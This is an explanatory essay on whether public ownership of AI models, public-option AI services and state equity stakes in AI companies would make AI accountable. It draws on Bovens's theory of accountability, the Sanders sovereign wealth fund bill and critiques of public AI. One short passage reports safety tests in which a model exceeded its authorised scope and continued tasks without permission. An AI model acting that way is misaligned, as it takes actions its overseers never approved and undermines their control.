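# Public ownership of AI models and public-option AI: does it make AI accountable?

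## What a publicly owned AI model is, and what accountability requires

A publicly owned AI model is one whose weights and operation belong to a government, a public corporation, a public university or an intergovernmental body. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, many billions of them in a large model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, own nearly all frontier models, meaning the most capable at a given time. Public bodies have built or funded smaller models, such as SEA-LION, a Singaporean project for Southeast Asian languages, and Apertus, which Swiss public universities developed.

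The case for going further usually begins with who makes the decisions about AI. In *Policy 101*, a primer from Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir object that a handful of companies develop frontier models built on decades of publicly funded research. They recommend publicly owned alternatives under political oversight. By mid-2026, some version of the idea had supporters who seldom agree with each other. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026) reported that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had both expressed interest in the United States taking stakes in AI companies. A few weeks later, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was floating the idea of leading AI companies giving five per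 cent of their equity to US sovereign funds.

The phrase "public AI" obscures differences in what these people want. In an essay for Aspen Digital, Diego Burga quotes a definition by Joshua Tan of the research group Metagov, under which public AI is "publicly accessible, publicly funded, publicly provisioned, or governed by a public body". A model can therefore qualify through state funding alone, even if no public body has any say in what it does. Whether ownership would let citizens hold AI to account depends on which parts of the system the public owns and on what accountability involves.

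### What the owner of each layer decides

Writers on public AI often describe an AI system as a stack of layers. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three core layers (compute, data and models), with the applications people use on top. To see who decides what, it helps to split the model into its weights and its behaviour specification, the written rules a developer trains the model to follow.

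Compute is the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. Its owner decides who gets machine time and for what, and can end a project by withdrawing it. Some governments already provide compute to researchers and developers without owning any model, through programmes such as the American NAIRR pilot and the European AI Factories. Renting is still the norm, however, and if a ministry runs its model on rented machines, their owner can switch the model off. According to the *Public AI Policy Brief* from Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, three American firms hold more than 65% of the cloud market, both in Europe and worldwide.

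Whoever chooses the training data decides which languages the model handles well, which country's laws and newspapers it learns from, and what is left out. These choices shape the model deeply, but they are a slow and imprecise way for an official to get a particular answer.

The owner of a model's weights can copy them, pass them to the army, or retrain them for a new purpose at a small fraction of the original cost. The owner can also publish them as open weights, which anyone may download and run. Publication ends the owner's monopoly and lets outsiders examine the model. However, the owner can still keep an altered copy in private, and that copy may behave differently from the version outsiders have studied.

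A behaviour specification covers what the model refuses to do and whose instructions it follows when those of the developer, a business customer and an ordinary user conflict. Suppose a police department asks a model to compile a list of people who organise protests. Whoever wrote the specification has in effect already decided how the model should respond, but training does not always produce the behaviour that the rules describe. The specification also depends on who holds the weights, because anyone who has them can write different rules and retrain the model.

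Deployment, finally, means running the model for users. The operator sets the price and decides who gets access, which version they use, what standing instructions the model receives before a user's request, and how long to keep records of conversations. An inquiry into misuse would need those records as evidence, but a government could also use them to watch its citizens.

In practice, different bodies hold different layers of an AI system, such as compute, data and models. *Public AI* therefore ranks projects on six levels, from commercial services with some public attributes to infrastructure that is public at every layer. It advises governments to make systems more public rather than insist on fully public ones. It expects dependence on commercial compute to persist and sees fewer obstacles at the data and model layers. This advice is sensible for reducing dependence on companies. The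 benefit of full public ownership for accountability is less clear, because an owner that holds every layer can change what the system does without anyone else's cooperation.

### Control and accountability

Advocates of public AI tend to treat control and accountability as the same thing. Public AI Network's *Public AI White Paper* (2024) includes public accountability in its definition of public AI, and explains it as the public having ultimate control of development and everyone having a chance to participate. Under a standard scholarly definition, neither control nor participation amounts to accountability.

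Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is an official or an organisation, and the forum is whoever has the standing to call the actor to account, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. The forum need not impose the sanction itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their findings, so they rely on a parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency.

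Control is the power to decide what a system does. Bovens uses the word to mean having power over someone, exercised through orders, budgets and laws. None of these requires the person in control to explain their decisions. Participation happens before a decision, whereas accountability looks back at what the actor did, although officials who expect questions often behave better beforehand. Bovens also does not count transparency alone as accountability. Publishing a document helps a forum but does not ensure that any forum will read it and act.

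A government body can have complete control of an AI model without being accountable for how it uses it. Suppose an interior ministry owns a model, including the weights and the data centre, and employs the staff who run it. The minister orders the staff to rewrite the behaviour specification so that the model will draw up a list of protest organisers, and classifies the order. The model produces the list. No law requires the minister to report the change, the audit office has no right to see the specification, and nobody on the list knows enough to sue. The ministry would become accountable, with no change in its control of the model, if a parliamentary committee could demand the order and question the minister, and parliament could remove a minister whose answers it rejected.

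Ownership also changes which forums can hold the actor to account. A minister who runs a model answers to parliament in a way that a chief executive does not, and state auditors can examine the spending. But Bovens notes that most European countries exempt public bodies from criminal liability. When he wrote, only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted it for both central and local government. Where that exemption applies, if the state takes over a company's model, the organisation running it can no longer be prosecuted, even if its officials still can be.

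Bovens offers several standards for judging an accountability arrangement, and two of them bear directly on public AI. The democratic standard is whether elected bodies can monitor the executive (the president, or the prime minister and ministers, with the departments and forces they direct) and make it change course. The constitutional standard is whether the arrangement curbs abuse of executive power. He warns that an arrangement can do well on one and badly on the other. A model under a minister's direct command fits the democratic standard well, since voters choose a parliament, parliament supervises the minister, and the minister instructs the model. But such direct command leaves very little to stop a minister who means to abuse it. A good part of the disagreement over public AI is between people who apply different standards, often without saying so.

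### Forms of ownership

The simplest form of public ownership is a ministry-run model, which civil servants or contractors build and operate under the minister's direction. A public corporation stands outside the ministries, with its own board and legal identity. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* cites the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American federal power corporation founded in 1933, as a precedent for public management of computing capacity, electricity and data. Universities and other public research institutions can also train a model, and they usually publish it, as the Swiss developers of Apertus did. A government shareholding makes the state one of the owners of an existing company. An intergovernmental laboratory, like the European particle-physics organisation CERN, belongs to several states, which govern it through a joint council.

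Statutes differ from country to country, so the table gives the usual pattern for each form, with some of the common exceptions.

| Form | Who sets behaviour | Who appoints and dismisses the managers | Who pays | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry-run model | The minister, through civil servants | The minister or head of government, within civil-service law | The ministry, from a budget that parliament votes | Parliament, state auditors and courts, unless secrecy law keeps them out |
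| Public corporation | The board, within the founding statute | Ministers or the head of government usually appoint the board, and the board appoints the chief executive; some statutes allow dismissal only for stated causes | Users through fees, the state through grants, or lenders | Auditors, parliamentary committees, the supervising ministry and courts |
| Public-university model | The research team and the university's leadership | The university's governing body, which the state may partly appoint | The state, through research grants and core funding | Funders, auditors and scientific peers; anyone, for whatever the university publishes |
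| Government shareholding | The company's management, subject to any state veto | The company's board, which the voting shareholders elect | Investors and customers; the state pays for its stake, unless the company gives it | Regulators and the company's auditors; shareholders see what company law or a special agreement allows |
| Intergovernmental laboratory | The management, under a council of member states | The council | The member states, by agreed contributions | The members' delegates and appointed auditors; national courts often lack jurisdiction |

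When something goes wrong in a large organisation, outsiders struggle to establish who was responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Ministries usually deal with this through hierarchy, with the minister taking the blame in public and questioning subordinates in private. A public corporation is a legal person, so a court or an auditor can proceed against it as a whole without first identifying the individual responsible.

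The shareholding row covers very unequal arrangements. Kim mentions proposals for publicly held shares without votes, which would pay citizens part of the profits but give them no say over the model. A golden share does roughly the reverse, since it carries a veto over certain decisions whatever the size of the holding. In the United States, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes holdings that include about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a golden share in U.S. Steel. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the administration had acquired these stakes without congressional approval, whereas Congress had authorised the bank rescues of 2008. He also objected that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now owns part of some of the teams. In Bovens's terms, a regulator that should serve as the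 forum has acquired an interest in the actor's success. Congress could make a shareholding more accountable by legislating for reporting duties, but a government can acquire the shares before any such duties are in place.

### Why obedience matters

An obedient system is an AI system that reliably does what its authorised controller instructs. Owners and their customers want this, because a model that does something other than what they asked is useless at best. But the more reliably a system follows its controller, the more it matters who the controller is. At present a minister's order passes through many officials, any of whom may object, leak it or later testify about it. An obedient model doing those officials' work would do none of this. It would carry out an abusive instruction as faithfully as a lawful and well-supervised one. A disobedient model would not be a substitute for accountability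 either, since no parliament chose it and no court can fine it.

Reliable obedience is an assumption. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and continued with tasks without asking permission. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported that the preceding version exceeded the authorised target in 0% of cases in one test of whether it stayed within scope, against 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so obedience does not always improve from one version to the next.

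### The positions and what divides them

Supporters of a public option want a publicly provided AI service, open to all, that competes with private ones. Others, including the backers of Senator Sanders's bill, want the public to own a share of the leading companies, because a rival service would leave the most important decisions with those companies. Supporters of a CERN for AI want several states to fund and govern one laboratory together, so that no single government or company controls it. Critics answer that an obedient, state-owned model gives whoever runs the executive a more powerful tool, whatever the project's founders intended.

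These positions rest on different expectations about how a public owner would behave, and evidence from older public institutions can test some of them. One dispute is over who can dismiss the managers, and whether a manager could refuse an improper instruction without being dismissed. Another is over who pays, since a government that sets the budget each year may be able to influence managers without giving orders. A third is over whether public models are good enough to attract users, because a model that hardly anyone uses gives citizens little leverage over private AI and gives a government little power over citizens. The hardest question is whether safeguards can bind an owner that also makes the law and commands the police.

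## The case for a public option beside private AI

Most Americans first heard the phrase "public option" in the health-care debates of 2007 to 2010, when reformers proposed a government insurance plan that people could buy instead of a private one. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Anne Alstott later developed the idea into a general theory. They define a public option as a government programme that provides an important service at a reasonable cost and coexists with private options offering the same service (quoted in Kahn 2026, *The Public Options Tool Kit*). Americans already have many public options, such as public libraries beside bookshops and free public schools beside private ones, as Democracy Journal notes in an otherwise critical review of their book.

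A government could instead hand out vouchers for private services. According to Economics21, Sitaraman and Alstott expect a public option to do better than vouchers where access is fundamental to liberty or equality, and where markets work badly, for example because of monopoly. They also warn that companies that profit from a voucher scheme will fight to keep it, however wasteful it becomes. An AI voucher would pay for a citizen's subscription to a private chatbot and leave every decision about it to the company.

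The fullest proposal for AI comes from Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*. They want a federal agency, the Centers for AI Services, modelled on the one that runs American public health insurance. It would build large general-purpose models and offer them to all American consumers at a reasonable price. It might also run a simple chatbot, while private firms kept the more specialised products. They compare the agency to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. This comparison is a guess at the agency's size and doesn't estimate the cost of a frontier model. Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, describes the aim as a counterbalance to corporate AI, which would continue to exist.

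The Public AI Network's white paper, *Public AI*, argues that regulating companies is not enough, because regulation lets a society slow AI down but not direct it. Sanders and colleagues add that, when they wrote, the United States had no prospect of comprehensive regulation. They also expect private AI to get worse once a few firms dominate the market, as happened with ride-hailing, where investors subsidised fares until the competition had gone and then raised prices.

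Advocates expect a public option to make AI more accountable in several ways. Users could leave private companies for the public service, and competition would push those companies to match it. Citizens would have a say in how at least one model behaves, and the government would learn enough to regulate the rest. These claims rest on different assumptions, and a public service could achieve one of these benefits without the others.

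### Leaving a private provider

Suppose a company starts passing the contents of its users' conversations to advertisers. A user who objects can cancel, but if every rival also shares conversations, cancelling means giving up AI services. A public service with a binding rule against the practice gives that user an alternative. If enough people switch, the company loses revenue and its managers have a reason to reverse the decision.

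This works only if customers can switch easily, so *Public AI* calls for investment in data portability and in standards that let them change models. Even then, some of the people with the most at stake are not customers. If an employer uses a private model to reject job applicants, for example, only the employer can switch to another one.

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, apply the argument to governments as customers. Their example is Elon Musk, who could undermine American policy in a major war by withholding Starlink, the satellite internet service his company provides in Ukraine. A government with its own data centres, models and engineers would not depend on one supplier's goodwill. They think even a model reserved for official use would push contractors to make better offers, because the government could otherwise do the work itself. A commentary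 in Fortune (2026) also lists government-led model development among the options for American defence, alongside open-weight models built for military use and stricter procurement.

A public model built only for official use shifts bargaining power from contractors to the government. This helps citizens if a contractor was obstructing a policy that their representatives had properly adopted, but harms them if the contractor was refusing to help with something unlawful. It also gives citizens no service that they can use themselves.

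### The public service as a benchmark

Sanders and colleagues expect a public model to set a baseline for price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match or beat.

A hypothetical AI company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, the most the service is worth to them. Serving each subscriber costs $5, so the company makes $150 million a month. A public service then opens at $10 a month, which covers its costs. Subscribers find it slightly worse and value it at $18, so switching would leave them $8 a month better off. To keep those who are willing to switch, the company must cut its price to $12, which is the public price plus the $2 difference in quality.

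Whether the company does so depends on how many people would actually leave. If 6 million would, staying at $20 leaves it with 4 million subscribers and a profit of $60 million. Cutting to $12 keeps all 10 million and earns $70 million. The company cuts its price, and even subscribers who never looked at the public service save $8 a month. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Value of the quality gap to users | Subscribers who would leave at $20 | Profit at $20 | Price that keeps everyone | Profit at that price | What the company does |
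|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 6 million | $60 million | $12 | $70 million | Cuts to $12 |
| $2 | 3 million | $105 million | $12 | $70 million | Stays at $20 and loses 3 million subscribers |
| $9 | 6 million | $60 million | $19 | $140 million | Cuts to $19 |
| $12 | None | $150 million | $20 | $150 million | Changes nothing |

Once customers value the private model's higher quality at more than the $10 price difference, the company can ignore the public service. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this problem in *An Alternative to Regulation*, an early academic case for public AI, where they write that a public model has to be good, or at least competitive with private ones, "or risk irrelevance". The quality gap can vary between users. Sweden trained its GPT-SW3 model because ChatGPT handled Swedish poorly, and in a neglected language a modest public model could be the better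 product.

In the second row, the public service is nearly as good as the private one at half the price, but it still fails as a benchmark because too few people switch. With these numbers, about 5.3 million people must be ready to leave before private companies do better by matching it. *The Irony of Health Care's Public Option* finds this weakness in the American insurance proposal and concludes that a public option should not rely on people to compare plans and pick the best. For AI, that might mean making the public model the default in schools and public offices. This would add users, but it would also put many more citizens' questions on a government's machines.

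A subsidy can make up for poor quality. If the government in the last row gave its service away, it would pay $10 a month for each user, and the company would have to cut its price to $12 to keep users who are willing to switch. If the free service were nearly as good as the private one, the company would have to charge $2 to match it, which is below its costs, so it could not compete for those users. A Jotwell review of *The Public Option* describes the same dilemma in health insurance, where a small subsidy fails to make care affordable and a large one crowds out the private plans that the public option should coexist with.

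A public option can raise private prices as well as lower them. Kang (2023), in *The Public Option and Optimal Redistribution*, models a public service that lowers private sellers' prices by drawing away their customers but raises them by using up scarce inputs. Either effect can be larger. Among the studies he cites, one found that public pharmacies in Chile raised prices at private pharmacies by 1.1%, while another found that grocery chains cut prices when school lunch programmes expanded. Kang does not discuss AI, but advanced chips are a scarce input, and a large public laboratory would compete for them with both small and large private developers.

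A public option can push private companies to lower their prices more easily than it can push them to be open. Suppose the public service publishes its behaviour specification, and users value this at $1 a month. A private company can respond by publishing its own, or it can cut its price by another dollar and keep its specification private. It will choose whichever costs less. Competition makes companies open only as far as paying customers care about openness, and much of what a regulator or journalist would want to know matters little to someone who needs help with a spreadsheet.

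### A say in the behaviour specification

Sanders and colleagues propose that the government make the main design decisions, though it would not have to run everything itself. These decisions include what data to train on, what feedback to give the model in training, and whose interests to put first when limiting harm. Political oversight and public participation would then apply to decisions that companies now make in private.

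Such an agency might have to decide whether its model may help the police compile lists of protest organisers. The agency would publish a draft rule, and civil-liberties groups and police forces would comment on it. The board would then adopt a final version and explain its choice. Engineers would train the model on the rule and publish tests of how often the model follows it, and a legislative committee would question the board about the failures.

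The white papers propose several ways to organise public input. Vincent and colleagues mention hearings, learning from citizens' use of the model, and a plain vote. They regard this input as enforceable, unlike consultations about privately owned models, though its form would depend on how a country governs itself. *Public AI* calls for public participation from planning through to monitoring, with mechanisms that oblige developers to change direction after public feedback. It suggests citizens' assemblies or a public regulator as possible overseers.

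A government can consult citizens about AI without owning the models. Sanders and colleagues themselves describe Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies, in which the digital ministry and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked ordinary citizens how AI should behave and worked with private developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ownership adds the power to impose the result of a consultation, but a government with that power can also impose rules without consulting anyone.

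Advocates say little about how a public option would make AI accountable. Sitaraman and Pascal write that public AI would be democratically accountable, and explain in a footnote that political appointees would manage risks to the president, Congress would provide oversight, and the media would provide scrutiny. Congress and the press can hold an administration to account. Appointees who manage risks to the president may well prevent embarrassing mistakes, but they work for the person whose conduct is in question.

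Kahn, who supports public options, argues that they have built-in accountability because an elected government ultimately runs them. But she concedes that a corrupt administration can exploit them for its own enrichment between elections, and concludes that they need further accountability mechanisms that survive a change of leadership. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge "shifting political winds" and reply that the power to build public AI must go to institutions that act in good faith, but they don't explain how to ensure that it does.

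### Expertise for regulators

Vincent and colleagues argue that building and running AI gives public institutions practical experience that they cannot get by writing rules, and they list this advantage first. A regulator without this experience has to take a company's word for a lot. The company may say that a safety test would take six months, or that nobody can remove a certain behaviour without ruining the product. An engineer who has done similar work can often tell whether this is true.

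Sitaraman and Pascal similarly argue that officials who understand the technology can judge a contractor's proposal, recognise an inflated price and decide what to build themselves. They also want the government to train frontier models for safety research, because they think private companies invest too little in it. *Public AI* expresses the hope that people trained in public projects will later move to regulators, the civil service and private firms, and take their standards with them.

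The expertise gained from building a public option is the benefit that depends least on its popularity. A public chatbot that nobody prefers to a private one will not change any company's prices, but the people who built it will still have learned how to build one, as Vincent and colleagues point out. That knowledge directly supports accountability in Bovens's sense, because it helps an outside body question a company and judge the answers. The regulator still needs legal powers to demand those answers. It also needs some distance from the public service, because an agency that competes with the companies it inspects will have its own reasons to find fault with them.

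Engineers might gain much of this expertise through a cheaper programme that tests private models or trains smaller ones, without a national consumer service. The need for expertise is therefore a stronger argument for a capable public laboratory than for a public option.

### Why the white papers do not insist on state ownership

Sitaraman and Pascal use a strict definition, which requires the government to fund, own and run parts of the AI system. By that standard, they find the American NAIRR pilot not truly public, because private firms contribute much of the computing time it hands out. Sitaraman's later work with Karun Parek covers nine countries. Vanderbilt Law School's summary of that work, *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, lists public options as only one of four approaches that governments take, alongside outsourced provision, networked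 collaboration and "state-corporate fusion".

Most of the white papers define public AI more loosely. The Public AI Network asks whether everyone has access, whether the public has ultimate control, and whether the results remain public goods permanently. *White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), written for Bertelsmann Stiftung and published by the think tank Open Future, judges how public a project is by its attributes (such as openness), its purposes, and who controls it. According to the Economic Security Project, the Mozilla Foundation describes public AI in terms of public goods, public orientation and public use. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) counts universities and non-profits, as well as governments, among the institutions accountable to the public.

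One reason for the looser definitions is that public AI still depends on commercial suppliers. Sieker and colleagues therefore recommend coordinating different bodies at each layer instead of building a complete public system. *Public AI* says that public ownership used to be the simple way to keep a public good public but may not be feasible everywhere. A footnote gives the more political reason that the word "public" is meant to unite a coalition, and the Network hopes the word can be "vague but exciting".

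If state ownership alone made an AI model public, a secret surveillance model that an interior ministry ran for its own use would qualify. Under a definition based on access, purpose and control, the model would fail on access and probably on the other two.

But critics can use this definition in two ways. If state ownership does not make a model public, advocates of state ownership still have to show that it would make AI accountable. And if a non-profit or a university can satisfy the definition, advocates must also explain why the state should own anything when it could pay others to build open models and attach conditions to the money. Tan and colleagues come close to recommending that kind of funding. They suggest that governments could require funded projects to give auditors access, and they point to the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that uses donated computing power to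 run public models for anyone free of charge.

### Whether a government can hire the staff

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and previously worked in government supercomputing, responds to Sitaraman and Pascal's paper almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI*. His main objection is to their hope that an affordable, mission-driven staff would build public AI. He calls this "patently absurd", although he believes in the public mission more than most people in the industry do.

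Lockwood writes that to compete for leading researchers, the government would have to pay them more than the president earns. But he does not think higher salaries would be enough, because agencies work slowly, by consensus, and seldom get rid of poor performers, and ambitious engineers dislike both. He expects the best people to keep leaving for private companies until the government can offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a culture that supports them. Government work also halts when Congress fails to pass a budget, and a private company would not tolerate a data centre full of expensive chips standing idle for days.

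Supporters of public AI reply with examples of difficult things governments have done. Sanders and colleagues cite space telescopes, nuclear weapons and particle colliders, and argue that public funding can carry a project through failures that would make a company give up. Tan and colleagues add GPS, the internet and CERN. Lockwood anticipated this reply. He says governments led in fields where there was no commercial interest, and nobody was offering rocket engineers several times their salary to work on advertisements. His claim is too sweeping, but AI does attract more commercial interest than the moon landing did, and the examples do not answer the point about pay.

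The Ash Center at Harvard proposes recruiting technical talent into government, training existing civil servants and cutting back on outsourcing. These sensible measures would help government buy and regulate AI, but they do not explain why a researcher with a much better private offer would accept a civil-service post.

Lockwood's own examples support a stronger reply. He notes that contractors already run national laboratories such as Oak Ridge for the Department of Energy, and he considers these arrangements a success. Lockwood was a contractor during a budget lapse, and his employer kept paying him. A public owner could use contractors in the same way, or set up a public corporation with its own pay scale. Sanders and colleagues also say that the government could contract with private providers. Contracting would ease the staffing problem but give up some of the independence from contractors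 that Sitaraman and Pascal wanted.

Advocates can also lower their ambitions. Sieker and colleagues recommend one state-of-the-art open model and a range of smaller specialised ones, and would rather build lasting public skills than simply compete with commercial laboratories. This would require fewer of the people Lockwood thinks the state cannot hire. But public models can serve as a benchmark only if they are nearly as good as private ones, and Tan and colleagues admit that the European Union's largest current effort is still unremarkable compared with the leading open-weight families. A cheaper and more realistic public option would probably still serve neglected languages and train regulators, but it would have less influence on the largest companies.

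Lockwood cites almost no data and says he is neither an AI expert nor a policy specialist. His critique rests on his own experience of working in both the public and private sectors. But the replies do not answer his claim that a government offering ordinary public-sector terms will struggle to keep enough good people to build models that match the leading private ones.

### Access is not accountability

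Tan and colleagues reject the claim that free chatbots have already opened AI to everyone, arguing that "access is not governance". A company can withdraw a free service, as Alibaba did in April 2026 with the free version of its programming tool Qwen Code. The argument is a good one, and it applies equally to a public service, because people can use a government's model every day without knowing who changed its instructions.

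*Public AI* lists accountability separately from access and says that participation must come with "binding and meaningful oversight." It does not specify who would oversee developers or what the overseer could do to one that ignored it. It suggests that a public regulator could take on the task in countries with healthy democracies, but this excludes the cases critics worry about most.

Lockwood objects that companies do answer to someone, since their share prices generally fall when they harm society, and that powerful private citizens can influence a government through campaign donations. The point about donations is fair, but share prices are a weaker check than he suggests, because investors respond to harm when it threatens profits, and harm to people who are not customers often doesn't threaten them.

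A well-run public service would give users an alternative and help the state question private companies. Both benefits are worth having, but neither would require the public service to explain its decisions. Private companies would still make the decisions about their own models, though a good enough public service would put them under somewhat more pressure.

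## The case for public ownership of the leading AI companies

Supporters of public ownership want the public to become a shareholder in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google or to take the companies over. Americans proposed several such plans in 2026, and the most important difference between them is whether anyone acting for the public could block a company's actions.

Suppose a company sells landlords a tenant-screening model that wrongly rejects many applicants. If the state owns 5% of the company in non-voting shares, citizens collect part of the profit from the model but have no more say over it than before. If the shares carry votes, the state's representatives can ask the managers why the model rejects so many people, and vote against directors who keep it on sale. Only the voting shares let the state act as a forum, in Bovens's terms.

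### Half the votes under the Sanders bill

The most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in stock. A new fund at the Treasury would hold the shares, and a commission would vote them.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. The bill's definition of AI business includes data centres, chips, advanced robotics and models trained using at least 10^25 computing operations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part. Google's parent, for example, would have to separate its AI business from its advertising.

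The bill requires the Treasury to hold half of a company's total equity immediately after the 50% tax in shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 new ones to the government. Issuing only 50 would give the government a third of the company. The same split applies to every class of share, including any that gives founders extra votes. The fund would therefore hold half of each company's votes, and a founder who had 60% of the votes before the tax would have 30% afterwards. Any later issue of shares would trigger a matching transfer to the fund.

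With half the shares, the fund could block a decision but might not be able to pass one alone, because if every other shareholder opposed it, the vote would tie and the proposal would fail. In practice, many shareholders don't vote. If the owners of 80% of the private shares voted against the fund, it would still have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or about 56%. That would usually be enough to elect directors, though mergers commonly need a majority of all shares. The fund could also end up with more than half of the shares, because the bill calculates the penalty for underpaying as if the tax were 60%.

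The President would appoint seven commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and at most four could belong to one party. The President would choose from lists of candidates, which the Senate majority leader would supply for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* calls these lists bipartisan, but the minority party's leaders would supply no names. The majority leader or the Speaker would have to consult the senior minority member of a committee for five of the seats, but nobody for the chair and vice-chair. A party that held the White House and both houses could therefore propose and appoint all seven commissioners, filling three of the seats with sympathetic independents. If the courts allow it, the bill would also limit the President's grounds for dismissing commissioners.

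The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the bill does not rank these goals. A model that automates call centres might improve a company's solvency and eliminate thousands of jobs, so the commission could justify voting either way. This makes it harder for Congress or the public to show that the commission has failed.

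Shareholders do not normally vote on a model's behaviour specification, so the commission would influence it through the board. Suppose a company's managers decide to let police departments use its model to list protest organisers. The fund's directors could demand an explanation and vote against the plan. If the other directors overruled them, the commission could try to replace those directors at the next election. The bill would protect the fund's directors from lawsuits by other shareholders when they put the five goals ahead of profit. Few directors would dare to do this without that protection, but the protection also removes one way to hold them to account.

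The commission would publish its votes every quarter and report each year on the positions its directors had taken. But the annual report would leave out important information that the company had not made public. Citizens might learn that the commission had supported a director without learning what the police had asked the model to do.

The financial side of the bill is less certain than the votes. Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that an annual dividend of 5% could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The bill lets Congress appropriate that 5% for direct payments or public services, but bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies were not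 profitable. That 5% would be $350 billion a year. Since private investors would own the other half of every company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive that much.

### Stakes that leave decisions to the company

In June President Trump said of the AI industry that "pieces could be given to the American public", Roll Call reported. He was discussing voluntary stakes, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). In April OpenAI had proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Later reports suggested that the company might donate shares to start the fund, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. Another idea was to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the government-seeded investment accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants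 a Piece of the AI Boom*, which cited Semafor. By July the White House had released no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

The sums would be much smaller than under the Sanders bill. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that price, the 5% stake Altman floated would be worth $62.5 billion, or a little under $200 per American. If a fund paid out 5% of this each year, each person would get about $9 a year. A 5% shareholder also has very little influence over a company, even with voting shares.

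Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. One speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggests other possible motives, such as befriending the President or securing government contracts. A company could pursue all of these aims at little cost by giving the government a small stake.

The stakes the government already holds show how it might treat an AI holding. The Commerce Department replaced a Biden-era grant to Intel with an equity stake (Wilkins and Tucker, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, 2026). IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) puts the investment at $8.9 billion. By July the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid, an unrealized gain for taxpayers. Oversight is weaker than it was for the $700 billion bank rescue fund of 2008. Congress gave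 that fund a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and federal auditors also examined it. Today's holdings have none of these, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). The Sanders bill, which would create a far larger fund, doesn't provide for a special inspector either.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts public stakes in AI companies but wants to keep the government from using them to direct the companies. He proposes a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The law would cap or suspend the fund's votes, and the fund would either take no board seats or fill them with independent trustees who have a narrow financial brief. The government would get no special power over what models may say. General laws, enforced by independent regulators and courts,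 would set the rules on content and safety.

This design limits political interference by giving up most of the influence Sanders wants. Kalash also proposes other conditions for companies that benefit from public computing power, contracts or research grants, such as giving outside researchers access or depositing safety documents with a third party. These conditions could do more for accountability than the shares, and a government could write them into a contract without owning any shares.

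### Taking over the companies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (co-author of the public-option proposal, not the senator) go further, but call for nationalization only if the companies fail. They doubt that the leading laboratories can stay profitable, because their models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are only a little behind.

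If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders would split each of them in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. Local or regional bodies would own the computing side and run it like a water or electricity utility. Schneier and Sanders expect the resulting models to be open, free of advertisers' money and trained only on properly licensed data.

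The public owner would then hold every layer described earlier, from the chips to the behaviour specification. It could make all the improvements Schneier and Sanders hope for, but a later government could reverse them. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to supervise the laboratories but do not say who would appoint the directors, or on what grounds anyone could dismiss them.

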